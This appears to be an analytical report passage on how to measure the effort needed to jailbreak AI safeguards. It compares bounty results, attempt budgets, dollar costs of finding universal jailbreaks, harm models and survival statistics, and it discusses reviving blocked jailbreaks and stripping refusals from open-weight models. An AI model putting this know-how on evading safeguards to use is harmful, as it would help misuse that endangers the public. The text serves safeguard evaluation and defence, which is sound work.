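| Version | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Time to find, as reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
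| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Nobody broke the prototype in 3,000 hours of red-teaming. The first row shows a later version, which refused far fewer requests, and people found four universal jailbreaks for it.

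From the first version to the last, the rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell by 73%, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts. But the last rate is based on a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the final version had been as weak as the first, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The lack of universal jailbreaks in the final version is even weaker evidence, since there would have been about a 32% chance of finding none at the first version's rate. The classifiers probably improved, but there were too few jailbreaks to measure by how much.

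Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants examples of how grading would work, and changed the rewards.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final version had the longest minimum time to a high-risk jailbreak, at 30 hours. This is partly because testers found only one such jailbreak in that version. Under the exponential model, if jailbreaks took 30 hours on average in every version, the fastest of 13 would take about two hours on average, while a single jailbreak would take 30. The 30 hours also counts only the time of the person who succeeded. The whole group spent 1,736 hours per high-risk jailbreak.

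Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the third version without finding a universal jailbreak. The most important result, reported in a footnote, is that experts outside the programme found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A crowd's failure is therefore poor evidence about what a well-equipped expert can do, even when the crowd is large and the prize is $35,000.

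### What a jailbreak bounty measures

Top rewards for universal jailbreaks have stayed within a fairly narrow range. Anthropic offered $15,000 in its first test, $20,000 in the public challenge and between $25,000 and $35,000 in the later ones. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions.

Anthropic wanted more universal jailbreaks and fewer narrow ones, so it raised its bounty for the first kind to $35,000 and paid less for the second. The increase was not a response to a measured rise in difficulty. Like Apple's awards, the amounts reflect which reports the company wants.

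Jailbreak bounties don't closely track the cost of the work. A $25,000 reward is more than twenty times the labour cost of the UK institute's seven-hour jailbreak. But as a group, the participants in Anthropic's tests earned only about $20 an hour in the first test ($95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours) and $15 an hour in the challenge ($55,000 in total). Many of them presumably took part for the experience, recognition or enjoyment.

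An unclaimed $35,000 reward is hard to convert into hours of work. For hobbyists content with $15 an hour, it would pay for about 2,300 hours. A consultant who charges $150 an hour would break even at 233 hours if she were sure of winning, but at only 23 if she had a one-in-ten chance. If consultants don't take part, the unclaimed reward mainly shows what hobbyists couldn't do.

Rival buyers affect jailbreak bounties less than they affect the price of phone exploits. Jailbreaks don't seem to have a public market where brokers bid millions, perhaps partly because jailbreaks don't last. Apple has to wait for people to install a patch, whereas an AI developer can block a jailbreak for all its users at once. A low bounty could therefore mean that jailbreaks are easy to find, that they are worth little to anyone else, or that the developer has set a small budget.

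People who find jailbreaks can also report them to Mozilla's 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models from many developers. After a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 others. 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks, and the count doesn't show how serious each one was. But a developer that looks only at its own bounty programme may not know how many jailbreaks people have found.

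Publicity can be worth more to a researcher than a bounty. According to 0DIN, one researcher's bypass helped cause every customer worldwide to lose access to Fable 5. That probably did more for the researcher's reputation than a confidential report would have.

Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and published a draft scale for grading them from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. A jailbreak scores zero on the last factor if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. A jailbreak found in ten minutes and kept secret could therefore get the same score as one that took six months to find. The grade makes sense for deciding how urgently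 to respond, but it doesn't measure attacker effort.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI measures attacker effort in attempts. For GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 system card, it tested the model with automated attackers that could adjust their approach over several messages. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass 90% of the time with ten attempts but only 37% with a hundred. A refusal rate reported without a budget doesn't show this difference. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure or may be stuck with an approach that never works.

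In these tests, the model ran without the classifiers that protect it in use. OpenAI says the classifiers make a jailbreak much more difficult, so the results can't be compared with Anthropic's, which mostly measure how well its own classifiers work.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction. However, OpenAI warns in the system card that its fixed set of test prompts came from attackers trying to break earlier models, which makes those models look worse. If the cyber tests used similar prompts, the real improvement is smaller.

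Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, the time to a first jailbreak was longer than the hacker's claim suggests, but outsiders can't settle the dispute without an agreed standard for what counts as a jailbreak.

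Another jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. The model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure measures protection against one known attack, not how long an expert would need to find a new one.

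The table sets these figures beside the UK institute's.

| Who reported it | Measure of effort | Figure | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | Hours and payouts | About 4,720 hours, $95,000 | Ten of ten questions at half detail |
| Anthropic, public challenge | Hours, chats and payouts | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats, $55,000 | One jailbreak for eight of eight questions |
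| Anthropic, January 2026 | Hours and attempts | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Eight of eight questions at half detail |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 in July 2026 | None, only a block rate | Over 99% blocked | Getting one known technique past the new classifier |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts by an automated attacker | Results for budgets of *n* attempts | Any unsafe help within the budget |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra cyber tests | None, only a refusal rate | 91.5% refused | An answer to a forbidden request |
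| UK AI Security Institute | Expert hours | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | A high rate of compliance with harmful biology requests |

Even two rows that both give hours measure different things. The institute reports how long its experts took to succeed, while Anthropic reports how long all participants worked in total, including those who failed. Readers also can't convert attempts into hours, because the rate depends on the attacker. Participants in the January 2026 test made about 114 attempts per hour, and an automated attacker could make many more.

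Safeguards also change after the tests. The 1,736 hours were spent on the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5, and by November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Safeguards can change even without a new model. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the company admitted that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Two months later it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If all the requests it now lets through are harmless, the model may be as hard to misuse as before. But the looser filter may also have made misuse easier, and a jailbreak time measured in June can't show whether it did.

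## Making attacker effort comparable across AI safeguards

The hours it takes to jailbreak a model don't show how much harm its safeguards prevent. Having to spend seven hours finding a jailbreak might stop somebody acting on impulse but would hardly matter to somebody who has set aside a year.

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommended five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The principles encourage developers to involve outside testers or reviewers, but don't specify how many hours safeguards should withstand attack.

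Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system keeps risk below a stated level. Theirs is for an imaginary developer. Three of the paper's authors worked at the institute.

### From hours to expected harm

The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has completed after every hour spent evading the safeguards.

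These records feed a model of the yearly harm,

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the AI assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the world without AI uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

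The model represents safeguards as lost time. If every week of useful work also requires a week of jailbreaking, an attacker who gives up after 12 weeks gets only as far as she would have in six with an unprotected assistant. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 attempts a year.

| Weeks before giving up | People | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success if safeguards double the time |
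|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| Expected successes | – | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The unprotected assistant adds 3.6 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.5. If each attack does $50 million of damage, the added damage is $180 million a year without protection and $25 million with it. A developer with a limit of $50 million a year could release only the protected version.

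The result is very different if each attacker needs only one universal jailbreak that takes a 40-hour week to find and then keeps working, because each then loses one week instead of half their time. Interpolating between the values in the table gives about 4.3 successful attacks. The safeguards prevent only about a sixth of the added harm, even though 40 hours to find a jailbreak would be a record in the UK institute's published tests.

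### How far the model can be trusted

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", and argue that a developer can choose inputs that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If the assistant's help tempts 50% more people to try, the protected version leads to 2.7 successful attacks a year instead of 1.8. It then adds 1.4 successful attacks a year, nearly three times the original estimate.

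The model also treats attempts as independent, although one person can share a jailbreak with many others. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit, only because attackers need months of help. A month is far too slow for harms that take a few answers and an afternoon, and they leave that problem open.

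Another assumption is that attackers send the protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. A real attacker could take the difficult requests to a rival's model, so the safeguards may prevent less harm than calculated.

Estimates of *a* and *D* are mostly expert guesses, but they cancel out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards for the same model. In the example, doubling the time cuts the added harm by 86%, whether 100 people try each year or 10,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack, also recommends using its estimates for relative comparisons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common unit for misuse limits at all companies. That would work only if the companies also used the same guesses,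 since a developer could otherwise halve its reported risk by assuming half as many attackers.

### How a jailbreak differs from an exploit

Exploits and jailbreaks are both easy to copy. But an attacker still needs a way to deliver a copied exploit to a victim, and may only need to paste a copied jailbreak into a chat window.

Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. Apple may never learn of an attack on one iPhone, but an AI developer can log the conversation, ban the account and block the method within hours. The developer still can't take back answers the attacker has already saved.

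A spy who uses a phone exploit can tell whether it worked by checking whether she controls the phone, but a novice who uses a jailbreak may get a confident but wrong answer and lose weeks to it. It is unclear how much protection the risk of wrong answers gives. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve.

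Most of these differences affect how much effort it takes to use a jailbreak once somebody has found it, so testers need to report that effort separately from the effort of finding it. Smart-card testers already make this distinction. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives one score for working out an attack and another for carrying it out. Both scores depend on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment required. The method then adds the two scores, which suits jailbreaks less well because somebody who copies one from the internet only has to carry it out.

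How quickly the developer blocks jailbreaks can matter more than how long the first one took to find. If an attacker needs 100 answers and a jailbreak that took seven hours to find keeps working, she spends seven hours on evasion. In Clymer and colleagues' test, the developer updates its safeguards after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. At three answers per jailbreak, she needs 34 jailbreaks, which would take 238 hours if each took as long to find as the first. If she can revive a blocked jailbreak in an hour, the total is 40 hours. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to revive one by giving variations of a successful jailbreak to several red-teamers.

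They would also test account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds time to their score for each loss. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes ten hours and a red-teamer would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 40 hours.

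The imaginary developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when they cost less than a novice might pay. Each purchase would set an upper bound on the cost of breaking the safeguards, as in Schechter's scheme, and would let the developer block the method.

### What a comparable test must fix

For decades, safe makers have sold safes rated by how long they withstand attack. To earn the TL-15 rating, a safe must withstand two skilled testers with a set list of tools for 15 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. The clock runs only while they are using their tools, which would be a poor rule for jailbreaks because most of the work is thinking.

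No comparable standard exists for AI safeguards. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research organisation, there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or how they compare. A usable test might look like this:

| What the test fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Eight independent pairs with at least two years' jailbreaking experience |
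| Tools | A named AI model, a shared library of public jailbreaks and $2,000 of computing per pair |
| Access | An ordinary paid account, with no view of the classifiers' decisions |
| Harmful task | 30 biology requests that the developer hasn't seen |
| Success | One method that gets at least 24 accurate, detailed answers |
| Time limit | 80 hours per pair, including reading and planning |
| Safeguards | The exact version, the date and the share of harmless requests refused |
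| Reporting | Every pair's time, including those that fail or leave early |

The attackers' skill can change the result more than the model does. Timm and colleagues, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) were universal jailbreaks for at least one kind of misuse, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert-guided combinations succeeded far more often on Gemini than the random ones did on Grok, even though Grok was easier to jailbreak.

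A test also needs to specify the attacker's tools, because automation has cut attack costs. The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) is a model for fixing skill and time, because it defines levels of evaluator competence and estimates the work for each task.

Red-teamers may also get feedback that a real attacker can't. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers submit an answer every five minutes and see its score. They would pay red-teamers for success and exclude anyone with shares in the developer, who might profit from failing.

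GovAI wants results for each major version of a service, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Even a single service can change quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test differ from day to day.

### Estimating a median when some teams fail

In an imaginary test with the 80-hour limit, four of the eight teams find a jailbreak, after 6, 15, 31 and 48 hours. One team leaves after 22 hours because a member falls ill. The other three find none within the limit.

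The successful teams' median time of 23 hours leaves out the teams that failed, which worked longest. Counting those teams as 80-hour successes would also be wrong, since they might have needed 81 hours or 800. Medical researchers usually solve the same problem, which arises when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, with the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a team succeeds, the analyst multiplies the share of teams still without a jailbreak by the fraction of teams still trying that didn't succeed at that moment.

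| Hour of success | Teams still working | Estimated share without a jailbreak afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 15 | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 31 | 5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 48 | 4 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |

The share first drops below half at 48 hours, so the estimated median is 48 hours, about twice the successful teams' median. The team that left at 22 hours counts among those still working at hours 6 and 15 but not afterwards. This is fair if the team really left because of illness, but the estimate is too low if it left because it was stuck.

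If the 48-hour team had also failed, the share would have stayed at 60%, and the correct result would be "over 80 hours". A test can therefore produce a useful figure even when most testers fail to get past the safeguards.

Eight teams are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for this median runs from 15 hours to beyond the 80-hour limit. Two models with medians of 30 and 48 hours in tests of this size might well be equally strong.

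*TRACE* (2026) instead divides the total effort by the number of successes, as in the Pwn2Own example. That gives 362 hours for four jailbreaks, or 90.5 hours each. But a criminal could buy the jailbreak that the fastest team found in six hours, so the results should also include the shortest time.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same kind of survival analysis to AI agents, but measures attacker effort in strategies tried rather than hours. This makes automated tests easier to repeat, though one strategy may take far more work to devise than another.

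### FAR.AI's price list

Timm and colleagues have come closest to comparing companies. They estimate how much an attacker with their tools would pay in model usage fees to find one universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each combination of techniques on eight requests and keeps those that work on at least half. She then tests the remaining combinations on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works on 75% of them.

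In July 2026, this cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a jailbreak for any of five kinds of misuse. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report the cost for these models as more than $14,200.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how the attacker works. An attacker who skips the eight-request check pays $719 for a chemical weapons jailbreak for Grok instead of $102. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than the prices.

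The lower bound is less convincing because it probably isn't a separate estimate for each model. It is $14,200 for every model without a jailbreak, with or without the eight-request check, but it should vary with each model's fees under the published formula. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which may be the cheapest way past a strong safeguard.

Grok and Gemini yielded no universal jailbreaks for biology, but that may be partly because the AI judge that scored the answers missed some successful ones. In a check against human reviewers, it missed a third of the successful biology answers but only 11% of the successful cyber ones. If it missed a third of successful biology answers at random, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% standard. Ten biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 did meet that standard,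 so the misses can't have been spread that evenly, but comparisons between kinds of misuse still need caution.

### Success rate after a fixed number of attempts

Most academic studies report an attack success rate rather than time or money. This rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers within a fixed number of attempts. Such tests are easy to automate and to repeat after each update.

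As with OpenAI's tests of Astra, an attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack with 392 attempts per request and 31% for an attack with only one. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each. At a high randomness setting, the model answered 83% of the requests at least once.

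The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, and another always answers 30% of requests and never answers the rest. The first model looks safer after one attempt per request, but less safe after many.

| Attempts per request | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
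| 100 | 99% | 30% |

A developer could truthfully advertise either model as the safer one. *Fair ASR* (2026) therefore argues for giving all attacks the same number of calls to the target model. This makes success rates easier to compare, but they still don't show how quickly each attack succeeded. A model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth both score 100% after ten attempts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit for successes that took more steps, though somebody has to choose how much less.

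*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures how much computing an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. This puts very different attacks on one scale, but it also makes larger models look stronger. One attack needed 20 times as much computing against a model with 7 billion parameters as it did against one with 500 million. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computing, which would account for most of the difference. With a hosted model, the developer runs those computations and the attacker pays only the usage fee.

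Success rates are most useful for checking whether an update has weakened a safeguard against known attacks, but they are a poor guide to new attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found almost no successes. Experts who are timed as they try to break a safeguard can adapt in this way, unlike a fixed list of prompts.

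### Downloadable models need their own scale

Open-weight models are not protected by central patching, bans or classifiers. Their main safeguard is their training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can attack directly.

Resistance to chat-based attacks is a poor guide to how well a model's safety training holds up against other attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. With the extra training, the success rate of an attack that rewrites its prompts fell from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of an attack that uses the model's internal calculations rose from 36% to 67%, so the training apparently made the model easier to break for someone who had downloaded it.

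For open-weight models, testers could measure the computing, data and expert time needed to remove the refusals while keeping the model's abilities. They would need to do this before release, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. Whoever first removes the refusals can also share the altered model, so others may not need to repeat the work. A result of seven hours would therefore mean something very different for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, where the developer can make the attacker start again.

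### Can developers game a published target?

If customers or regulators start to compare jailbreak times, developers will have a reason to optimise for the test. A company could train its classifiers on the test requests, patch the testers' favourite techniques, or make its model refuse most questions about biology. Its jailbreak time would rise, but a criminal with a new technique might get through as easily as before.

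Testers can make each of these harder. Clymer and colleagues would hide the requests from the people who build the safeguards, and would let the developer train on the red team's attempts only through its normal patching. Timm and colleagues rewrite public jailbreaks before using them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones. They also plan to revise their attacks as methods change. Publishing false-positive rates, as GovAI proposes, would expose a company that had improved its score by refusing harmless questions.

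Outsiders can't check a test that is kept secret. Timm and colleagues offer the full version of their report to governments, developers and established security researchers on request, so some outsiders can check the work without the jailbreaks being made public. New requests and techniques make results harder to compare between years. Testers could make comparison easier by running part of the old test alongside each new one, and by retesting an older model if its developer still offers it with the original safeguards.

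Gaming a test mostly makes good results less reliable. A company that has prepared for the test may pass without being secure, but if independent teams still break its model in ten minutes, the preparation hasn't helped. Timm and colleagues therefore present their standard as a minimum. They say passing it doesn't guarantee security, but failing it means attackers can get through with methods that other companies already block.
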